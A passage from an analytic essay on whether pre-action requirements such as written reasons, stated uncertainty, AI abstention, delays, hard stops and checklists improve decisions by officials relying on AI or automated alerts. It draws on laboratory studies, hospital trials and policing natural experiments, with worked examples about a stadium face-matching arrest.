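| 2020, sixth | 1,235 | Repeat of the first 2012 experiment | −0.04 |

None of the 2020 effects is distinguishable from zero. It made no difference whether people signed on paper or on a screen, or whether they were students, local residents or online workers. The researchers later told the journal about some reporting errors in the 2020 paper and asked for a correction, according to a statement in Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*.

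The insurance experiment had a more serious problem. Before it began, customers in one group had supposedly driven an average of about 75,000 miles and those in the other about 60,000, a gap that random assignment would almost never produce among so many people. In August 2021, researchers published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) the following month. Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, thinks the fraud has distracted people from a more important lesson about the evidence available before it was exposed. At that point, the case for changing a government form rested on two laboratory experiments with a total of 161 people and a field trial whose groups did not match at the start.

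The failed replication compared signing first with signing last, and Kristal and colleagues say they cannot settle whether signing is better than not signing. Two comparisons found no difference between signing last and not signing. In an unpublished experiment by the original researchers, people who signed first cheated less than people who did not sign.

The participants were also lying for money, which is a different failing from trusting a camera too much. Nobody in these experiments read the declaration and decided whether to accept the claim. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that an early declaration works by itself as a moral reminder, but it does not show whether an inspector who reads "85 in 100 that this arrest is a mistake" will refuse to approve the arrest.

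### Measuring whether people rely on AI for the right reasons

An experiment on justifying AI-assisted decisions also needs a suitable measure of how people rely on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers study such reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. According to the review, how often people agree with an AI system does not show how its advice affected them.

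A study that reports only how often reviewers agree with a machine can miss large differences in their accuracy. In the invented stadium camera example, suppose that two officers each review 100 flags, of which 15 are correct, and each accepts 20. The first officer accepts 14 correct flags and six wrong ones. The second accepts three correct flags and 17 wrong ones, and so would wrongly arrest 17 people and let 12 wanted people go. Both officers agreed with the machine 20% of the time.

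Researchers often ask people for a judgement before they see the advice and again afterwards, to identify who changed a right answer to a wrong one. To test the inspector's form, researchers could do this with working officers, include some false matches, and randomly assign the officers to write reasons before approval, after it or not at all. They would also need a group who write reasons only when they reject a match, since many agencies require reasons for rejections.

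### From the laboratory to an arrest

The choice of participants can greatly affect an experiment's results. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with how sympathetic a party was and not with the law, whereas the students followed the law regardless of sympathy. A study using only these students to test a way of reducing the influence of sympathy would have found little influence to reduce.

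Errors can also be rarer in practice than in the laboratory. In Skitka's flying task, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events within a couple of hours. An officer who uses an accurate face-matching system might not encounter a false match for months, and someone who has never seen the machine fail has less reason to check it. Effects that appear on the first afternoon may also fade once officers learn stock phrases for their written reasons.

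The higher stakes officers face could change the results in either direction. The prospect of jailing an innocent person might make an officer more careful than a student. But officers, unlike students, also fear letting an armed man into a stadium, which encourages them to act on weak evidence. Students also can't avoid the requirement, because an experimenter records every button they press. An officer who dislikes the form can avoid it by describing the arrest as a conversation.

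Evidence from working offices is harder to find. Stiglitz (2025) notes that little observational evidence exists on whether requiring officials to give reasons makes them pursue the purposes of the law. The paper, *Empty Reasons?*, studies US federal contracting officials who had to give reasons for some contracts and not others.

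## Experiments on stated uncertainty and deliberate delay

Besides evidence and reasons, the inspector's form at the stadium has a row for the chance that the arrest would be a mistake. Two different figures could go in that row. The face-matching software might report 94% confidence in a match, while the inspector, who has seen the man's passport, thinks the match is probably wrong. The software's figure describes its own prediction, whereas the inspector's describes the decision to arrest and takes into account evidence that the software never received.

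Most experiments test whether people make fewer mistakes when they see the machine's uncertainty or have to wait for its answer. Evidence on how far to believe people's own statements of confidence comes mainly from studies of eyewitnesses.

### Flagging a doubtful prediction or withholding it

*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions. Under selective friction, the official sees every prediction, with a yellow flag beside those whose uncertainty is too high. Under selective abstention, the software withholds these predictions and the official decides those cases unaided.

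Both methods need a measure of uncertainty. For a prediction with two possible answers, the paper uses entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the software assigns to one of the answers. Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is 0.47, and at p = 0.6 it is 0.97. The agency chooses a threshold, and the software flags or withholds every prediction whose entropy is at or above it. A threshold of 0.9 bits, for example, covers every prediction with p between about 0.32 and 0.68.

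Suppose that software predicts whether each of 1,000 people will reoffend. It gives its answer a 90% probability in 900 cases and 60% in the other 100, and both figures are well calibrated. If it flags predictions with more than 0.9 bits of uncertainty, officials see 100 flags, and 40 of those predictions are wrong. Another 90 errors are among the 900 unflagged predictions, so the flag misses 90 of the 130 errors even though it works as designed. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 bits would catch every error, but only by flagging all 1,000 cases.

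Overconfident software makes this worse. If only 80% of the 900 confident predictions are correct, 180 errors go unflagged. Entropy is calculated from the software's own probability, so it can't reveal that the probability is wrong or that there is a fault elsewhere, such as a watchlist that still includes a man whose warrant a court cancelled last week.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well a system's confidence scores separate its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. This is different from calibration. A system that reports 90% confidence in every prediction and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an official can't use its scores to find the errors.

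### Who receives the flags

*Unequal Uncertainty* is a legal analysis of two hypothetical cases, a loan application and a prediction of reoffending, rather than an experiment. Its main concern is that software tends to be less certain about groups that are scarce in its training data. For example, if a lender's abstention rule sends 5% of applicants from a well-represented group to manual review and 20% from another group, the second group will wait longer and depend more on which loan officer reads the file, even if its members are equally creditworthy.

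The paper concludes that this is unlikely to be direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because entropy depends on many factors besides group membership, including data quality. It could be indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The lender would have to explain why it didn't use a less harmful method, such as recalibrating the software or showing the prediction with a flag. The paper therefore considers selective friction legally preferable, but leaves open whether it improves decisions.

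A flag can also do harm. The paper's main concern is that the software will tentatively predict a low risk and a judge, seeing the flag, will impose a strict sentence anyway. It cites evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. It attributes these overrides to lenders, but the study it cites, by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, examined American bail judges.

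The preference for friction is less convincing for a face match at the stadium. An officer might arrest the man if the software shows a doubtful match with a yellow flag, but no officer approaches him if the software withholds it. Abstention hurts a loan applicant by sending him to a slower process, but it can protect someone the police had no other reason to notice.

Public bodies also have a duty to look for such effects. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. *Unequal Uncertainty* infers that a public body should ask a supplier whether the software's probabilities are accurate within each demographic group before buying it. It also recommends logging the entropy, any flag, whether the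 official agreed with the prediction, and why.

### Waiting, or answering first

In the best-known experiment on delay, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. The workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and choose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others waited 30 seconds for it, had to answer before seeing it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three obstacles "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking.

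When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced an obstacle. With the obstacles, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions.

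Over all the questions, however, the obstacles made no significant difference. Participants got the whole decision right 33% of the time with AI and an obstacle, 35% with AI alone, and 17% without AI. An agency that added such a delay might reduce harm from the machine's mistakes without reducing the total number of mistakes. That could still be worthwhile for arrests, if wrongly following a match does more harm than wrongly ignoring one.

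The experiment tested a version of selective friction by showing one group the explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure, a message giving its percentage confidence. This group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. The three obstacles also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether waiting works better than answering first.

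The benefit also varied among participants. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles raised the share of correct complete decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could easily have been due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chooses a design based on staff preferences may therefore choose a worse one.

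The 30-second wait came before the suggestion appeared, while the AI was, according to the on-screen message, processing the image. The review period that Küsters and Conradie propose for air strikes would start after the recommendation, when the supervisor already knows which target the system has chosen. Buçinca's result supports hiding the output temporarily so that people can form their own view, but it does not show that people use a pause well once they have seen the answer.

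There is some newer support for starting without the machine. A small study of essay writing found that people who turned to a chatbot after partly working through a problem improved their critical thinking, according to Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?*

### Doubt in a language model's answer

Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences, and the wording can affect how people respond. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

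Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other methods in an experiment with 400 online workers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong, so the results are poor evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy.

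One group saw the ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability simply because a synonym would have worked as well, so the highlighting doesn't directly show whether the answer is wrong. The last group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

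The table shows how people responded on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed advice that didn't help | Ignored advice that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 56% | 34% |
| Fixed reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% |

All three methods reduced overreliance, though the fixed reminder's effect was only borderline statistically significant. Highlighting and the implicit answer also appear to have made people reject more good advice, but those increases could be chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. People who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would have reached 62%.

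The reminder was the only method that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it added little time. But Bo and colleagues made many comparisons and found no such improvement for the jars, so this one may be due to chance. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a fixed warning. An inspector with 590 forms might be ignoring it by the end of the evening.

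The drawback of extra effort was clearer in the experiment with the jars. The implicit version of the advice left out the last step of the calculation. Relative to the time they took over their first estimate, people given this version spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the total. If any movement towards the model's figure counts as following it, the share who followed unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%. Some people probably decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the effort, and an officer could decide the same about working through a difficult exculpatory report.

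In the same experiment, participants' confidence on the logic questions rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. Cau and Spano (2025) argue in *Beyond Awareness* that the results of working with AI depend strongly on how well people's self-confidence is calibrated, because it drives them to accept or resist suggestions. Officers could therefore record their estimate on a form before seeing the system's output and again afterwards. The inspector could tell from a large jump that the officer's confidence came mostly from the system.

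### Advice that appears only sometimes

When an AI withholds advice on some decisions, people treat the advice they do receive differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people online, asked them to make eight decisions about matters such as investments, credit cards and debt, and analysed the answers of 455. The AI gave one group advice on every decision but gave the other group none on two of the middle four, when the screen read "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

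Among the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who feel expert get tired of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement, and that occasional abstention relieves them.

Another possible explanation is that the self-rated experts were annoyed at being contradicted needlessly, rather than reacting to the lack of a pause. On the two decisions where the AI abstained for one group, it advised everyone in the other group to switch to a good option, even those whose first choice was already good.

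All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment couldn't test for overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends measuring both overreliance and underreliance. The AI also abstained at random, although participants had read that it would give advice when this was likely to help.

If police software withholds its doubtful matches and experienced officers start to accept more of the rest, the officers will make better use of the correct matches. But they may also accept more of the confident errors, which an entropy threshold lets through.

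### Reliance that grows with use

Most of these experiments lasted about 15 minutes or less, while an officer might use the same system for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that tools that look efficient at first can later make people less vigilant. He reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became less able to notice even obvious errors.

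This claim comes from *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), which compared chatbots that gave only instructions, only answers, or both. The article also claims, based on *Exploring the superiority of human expertise over algorithmic expertise* (Spatola, 2023), that outside expertise changes both people's decisions and their confidence in them, and that human experts have more influence than algorithms. The 2024 article gives no effect sizes for either claim, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly an official's vigilance would decline. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use, which an agency could do by planting a few false matches.

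A longer study is consistent with this. According to MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, researchers followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real. Participants were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without help had fallen 15 percentage points from its level before the study. About a quarter felt they were improving.

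A similar decline would undermine selective abstention, which leaves people to decide the most doubtful cases alone. People who have come to depend on the software for easy cases may be worse at hard ones than they were before the agency bought it.

### An eyewitness's first statement

Psychologists have studied how people state uncertainty most thoroughly in police line-ups, where a witness tries to pick out a suspect from a row of people or photographs. John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) reviewed this research in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* and concluded that identifications are remarkably accurate when an adult witness expresses high confidence at a first, properly run line-up, and more likely to be wrong when the witness expresses low confidence.

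Their conclusion depends on five conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect, and the others are known to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police tell the witness that the offender may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The witness states their confidence immediately, before anyone comments on the choice.

The last condition matters because confidence changes easily. In a 1998 experiment, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked a photograph was wrong. Those who were then told they had identified the suspect later remembered being more certain when they chose. The law professor Brandon Garrett found a similar pattern in the trial records of 161 people whom witnesses had misidentified and DNA later cleared. In 57% of these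 trials, witnesses said they had not been certain at first.

Critics doubt that the conclusion can safely be applied to real cases. James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer (2019) warn against using a pattern found across many witnesses to judge a single identification. Shari Berkowitz and colleagues, in *Convicting with Confidence?*, argue that police often don't meet the conditions and that courts may rely too heavily on a confident witness. Wixted and Wells themselves say that an unfair line-up seriously reduces the accuracy of even a highly confident identification.

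The accuracy of a confident witness also depends on how often police put the right person in the line-up. Suppose that such witnesses are right 95% of the time when half of all suspects are guilty. If only one suspect in five is guilty, and witnesses behave in the same way, they are right about 83% of the time. The same base-rate effect left only 15% of the stadium's flags correct. It is a particular danger after a face search, because the software picks out people who look like the offender, and an honest witness may also mistake an innocent lookalike for the offender.

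The research gives good support for recording a person's confidence early, before feedback can change it, but less for believing an officer's declaration on an arrest form. An officer who wants to make an arrest knows that a low confidence figure could prevent it, while a witness at a blind line-up doesn't know which answer the police want.

### Scoring the declarations

An agency can check officers' stated probabilities against results with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an action is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the action proved right and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

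Suppose that an officer states a 90% chance of being right for each of ten actions, and six prove right. The score is

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

Had the officer stated 60% each time, it would have been

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

An officer who claimed to know nothing and wrote 50% on every form would have scored 0.25, which is better than the confident officer's score. Writing 60% on every form is hardly better than writing 50%, because using the same figure throughout doesn't separate strong cases from weak ones. Another officer might state 80% for five actions, four of which prove right, and 40% for the other five, two of which prove right. That officer is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.20.

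If an officer's true chance of being right is q and the officer states s, the expected Brier score is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s². Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when s equals q, so exaggeration makes it worse. This discourages exaggeration only if the officer cares about the score. If inspectors approve every arrest with a stated chance of at least 80%, some officers who think the chance is lower will still write 80% and accept a poor score later.

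Ten actions can reveal only gross overconfidence. An officer whose true chance of being right was 90% would have six or fewer successes in ten about 1% of the time. At 70%, this would happen about 35% of the time, so six successes would be no reason to doubt an officer who had written 70%. An agency would need many more cases to detect moderate overconfidence, or have to pool the figures of officers who do similar work.

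It would also need results for actions that the inspector refused. If officers arrest only when they state a high chance of being right, nobody learns whether their low estimates were accurate. The identity check at the stadium partly solves this, because it can identify the man at the north gate without an arrest.

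## Hospital trials of prompts, hard stops and checklists

Hospitals can often find out what happened after someone blocked or delayed an action, because the patient is still on the ward. They also suit experiments because many doctors order drugs and tests by computer. Software can interrupt an order before it takes effect, and researchers can turn this on for randomly selected doctors. These trials test pre-action requirements on working professionals whose decisions affect real people, which the laboratory experiments mostly could not do.

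### A typed reason for each antibiotic

Antibiotics don't cure colds or flu, and they rarely help with acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of discouraging this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, each practice used none, one, two or all three of them, chosen at random:

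- **Accountable justification:** a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to respond to a prompt asking for a typed reason. The reason would stay visible in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record would state that there was no justification. Cancelling the order avoided the note.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the screen listed treatments other than antibiotics.
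- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", who wrote the fewest unnecessary prescriptions.

Clinicians in every group, including the control group, also received education about the guidelines. The table gives the share of visits for these illnesses that ended in an antibiotic prescription.

| Method | Start | Month 18 | Fall beyond that in the control group |
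|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Unnecessary prescribing fell by 18 percentage points with the typed reason, but judging by the control group, it would probably have fallen by 11 points anyway. A university news release by Hedt and Gersema, *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, wrongly gives 16 to 18 points as the reduction compared with the control group.

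Clinicians had to deal with the prompt when they placed the order, but nobody had to approve what they wrote. The trial tested the effort of typing a note together with the prospect of a colleague reading it, so it can't show which one clinicians disliked.

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the same practices for 12 months after the prompts stopped, covering 7,489 visits. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who no longer had to justify it, while in the control group it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The two groups no longer differed significantly. In the peer comparison group, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the control group's.

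The relapse fits the threshold model, in which a form discourages weak cases only while people have to fill it in, better than the idea that writing reasons improved clinicians' judgment of these illnesses. If their judgment had improved, the effect should have lasted longer. Linder and colleagues suggest that the effect of the emails may have lasted longer because clinicians came to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor, or because they quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared.

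Relabelling could have distorted the main result. A visit recorded as a sinus infection instead of a cold would not have been counted, because antibiotics are sometimes right for sinus infections. An earlier pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, offers some reassurance because prescribing for all respiratory infections together fell from 38.7% of visits to 24.2% in a year, which relabelling alone could not have caused. But the pilot found no significant effect of the typed reason on clearly unnecessary prescriptions, which fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole trial.

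### Newer trials

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tried similar methods to reduce unnecessary tests and treatment for older people. In an 18-month randomized trial at 60 practices, prompts drew clinicians' attention to possible harms and to their own reputation. HealthDay's *Clinician Decision Support Can Reduce Unspecified Testing in Primary Care* (2024) reports that clinicians who saw the prompts ordered fewer prostate cancer blood tests and fewer urine tests without a specific reason, and overtreated diabetes less often, than colleagues who received only education.

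HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that a year after the prompts ended, their effect on urine tests remained but their effect on prostate tests had gone. So a prompt can sometimes create a lasting habit, but an agency that withdraws one after a year of good results risks losing the benefit.

Another group of trials, INSPIRE, tested a prompt closer to an uncertainty declaration. Hospital doctors often start patients on extended-spectrum antibiotics, which kill a wide range of bacteria, in case the infection resists ordinary drugs. The software estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection and, if the risk was low, showed the doctor the estimate and recommended a narrower drug.

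*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports that prompts reduced the use of extended-spectrum drugs by 17.4% compared with routine practice in a trial with 127,403 patients at 59 hospitals. Two more trials followed in 2025, with improvements of 28% for skin and soft tissue infections and 35% for abdominal infections (Medical Economics, 2025). CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* reports that the prompts reduced the use of these drugs safely.

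In Buçinca's experiment with photographs of meals, showing people the AI's percentage confidence made no significant difference. The INSPIRE doctors saw a risk estimate only when the risk was low, and it came with a specific alternative. They also received education and feedback, so the trials can't isolate the estimate's effect. Software produced the estimate, so the results don't show what happens when an official has to state a chance of error himself.

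### A block that worked too well

Unlike a prompt, a hard stop prevents the doctor from going ahead, or at least makes it very difficult. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2010) tested a near-absolute block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding.

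The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to the block or to standard practice. Clinicians gave up the order for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under standard practice.

The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". Penn Medicine and Strom may disagree only about whether a delay counts as harm.

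At the standard-practice rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Nobody knows how many of those 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding, so we can't tell from these figures whether the block did more good than harm. The combination is usually a mistake but occasionally the right treatment, and a rule that treats every case alike will block appropriate orders along with mistaken ones.

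*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patients' health found a benefit there too. But prescribing can change as intended while patients get worse. Besides Strom's trial, the review notes an exception in heart surgery, where surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics.

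### Why doctors ignore most alerts

Hard stops are rare in hospitals, and doctors can override most alerts with a click. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

Many alerts are not worth obeying, so overriding them is not necessarily careless. The same review describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them, or about 44, clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 87% of the alerts would have dismissed about 42, fewer than the number judged insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

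Clinicians may miss the four important alerts among the others. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm.

More specific alerts can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that appeared when a patient's genes suggested they would break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient hadn't. Perhaps they thought, rightly or wrongly, that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again.

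Stronger alerts also change more orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, its warnings 54.2%, and its reminders about 1%. The hospital used different levels for different kinds of error rather than assigning them at random, so some of the gap may reflect how serious the errors were. Still, 52,146 reminders changed only 517 prescriptions. A similar reminder on a police screen would create a record that the officer had been warned but do little to change the officer's decision.

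The high override rates for drug alerts in hospitals are no reason to expect that officers will readily dismiss a face match. A doctor who overrides an alert goes ahead with the treatment, while an officer who dismisses a match leaves the man alone.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the team must stop to go through them at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. At the second pause, for example, staff confirm aloud who the patient is and which operation they are about to perform, and the surgeon says what might go wrong, including how much blood loss to expect.

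Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical safety checklist. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison across 101 hospitals in the province, which had begun to require public reporting of checklist use.

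| | Haynes, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after |
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a benefit as large as Haynes found but not a modest one. If the small fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the three months studied after adoption. Complications in children's surgery in Ontario did not fall.

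Defenders of the checklist blame the way hospitals used it. Ontario did not require team training before public reporting began, and hospitals reported their own compliance, at 98% or more after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted those figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. *Ten years of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Weiser and Haynes, 2018) also describes the checklist as difficult to put into practice.

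Urbach and colleagues accept that poor compliance may explain their result, but offer other explanations for the earlier success. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. Six of the 101 Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and any of them could have published that as a success, but three had significantly more, and chance alone would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals.

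At the Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This is weaker support for better implementation than it appears, because staff may skip items when a patient is bleeding heavily and likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the difference.

The dispute continued in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate in which Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande argued that studies show the checklist saves lives around the world, while Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the evidence was too weak to be sure. All 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review covering 2009 to 2021, were observational or before-and-after comparisons. Some better evidence comes from Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015), who introduced the checklist in random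 order across surgical specialities at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

The Norwegian result makes it plausible that a checklist prevents complications when staff use it well. But a government that orders every hospital or police station to complete a form should expect a result closer to Ontario's, where nearly every hospital reported completing the checklist and patients fared about the same as before.

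### How arrests differ from prescriptions

The antibiotic trial had a guideline that defined which prescriptions were unnecessary, so a doctor typing a reason knew how a critical colleague would judge it. An officer can't use a guideline to determine whether the man at the north gate is wanted, but a rule against arresting on a match alone could serve a similar purpose. Software could prompt the officer for a reason whenever the row for independent evidence was left blank, and an inspector could judge the answer without knowing who the man was.

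Doctors and patients also usually both want the patient to get better, whereas officers and suspects seldom share an aim. This difference is smaller for antibiotics than for most treatments, because unnecessary prescriptions help breed resistant bacteria that harm other people, just as a mistaken arrest harms someone other than the officer. Even so, a doctor gives up very little by withholding a useless drug, while an officer whose sergeant counts arrests gives up more by not making one and so has a stronger reason to find a phrase that satisfies the prompt.

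A hard stop on arrests would also put the risk on different people than a hard stop on drug orders. When software blocks a drug, the patient bears the risk of delay, whereas blocking an arrest protects the suspect and puts any risk on others. That makes a block easier to justify for arrests on weak evidence, provided that officers can quickly override it when someone is in immediate danger. Software that blocks an AI agent's requests needs the same kind of exception.

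Strom's trial ended early because researchers monitoring the patients found four delays within months. A police force that blocked weak arrests would have to look deliberately for equivalent cases, for example by checking whether officers later learned that anyone they had let go was wanted.

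## Natural experiments in policing, surveillance and bail

Strom assigned the drug block at random, but police forces and courts rarely let researchers do this with their rules. Researchers look for natural experiments, in which an authority changes a rule for its own reasons and researchers can use records to compare the people or periods it covered with those it didn't. Four American cases resemble parts of the inspector's form. They concern street stops in New York, police reports about pointing guns, FBI searches of intercepted messages, and bail in Kentucky. Only the Kentucky judges were responding to a risk score.

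### New York's memo of 5 March 2013

New York police may stop and question someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and sometimes search that person. For years, officers recorded each stop on a form with short fields and check boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in a notebook, but did not have to hand in these notes. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their written account of each stop and give the copy to a supervisor after the shift.

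The order came without warning. One day earlier, lawyers suing the city had asked a court for a similar change, which they had sought for ten years. The chief testified that the timing was a coincidence, while the lead lawyer called the memo "gamesmanship pure and simple". Either way, officers probably had no time to change their behaviour in advance, which would have made it harder to compare the days before and after the order.

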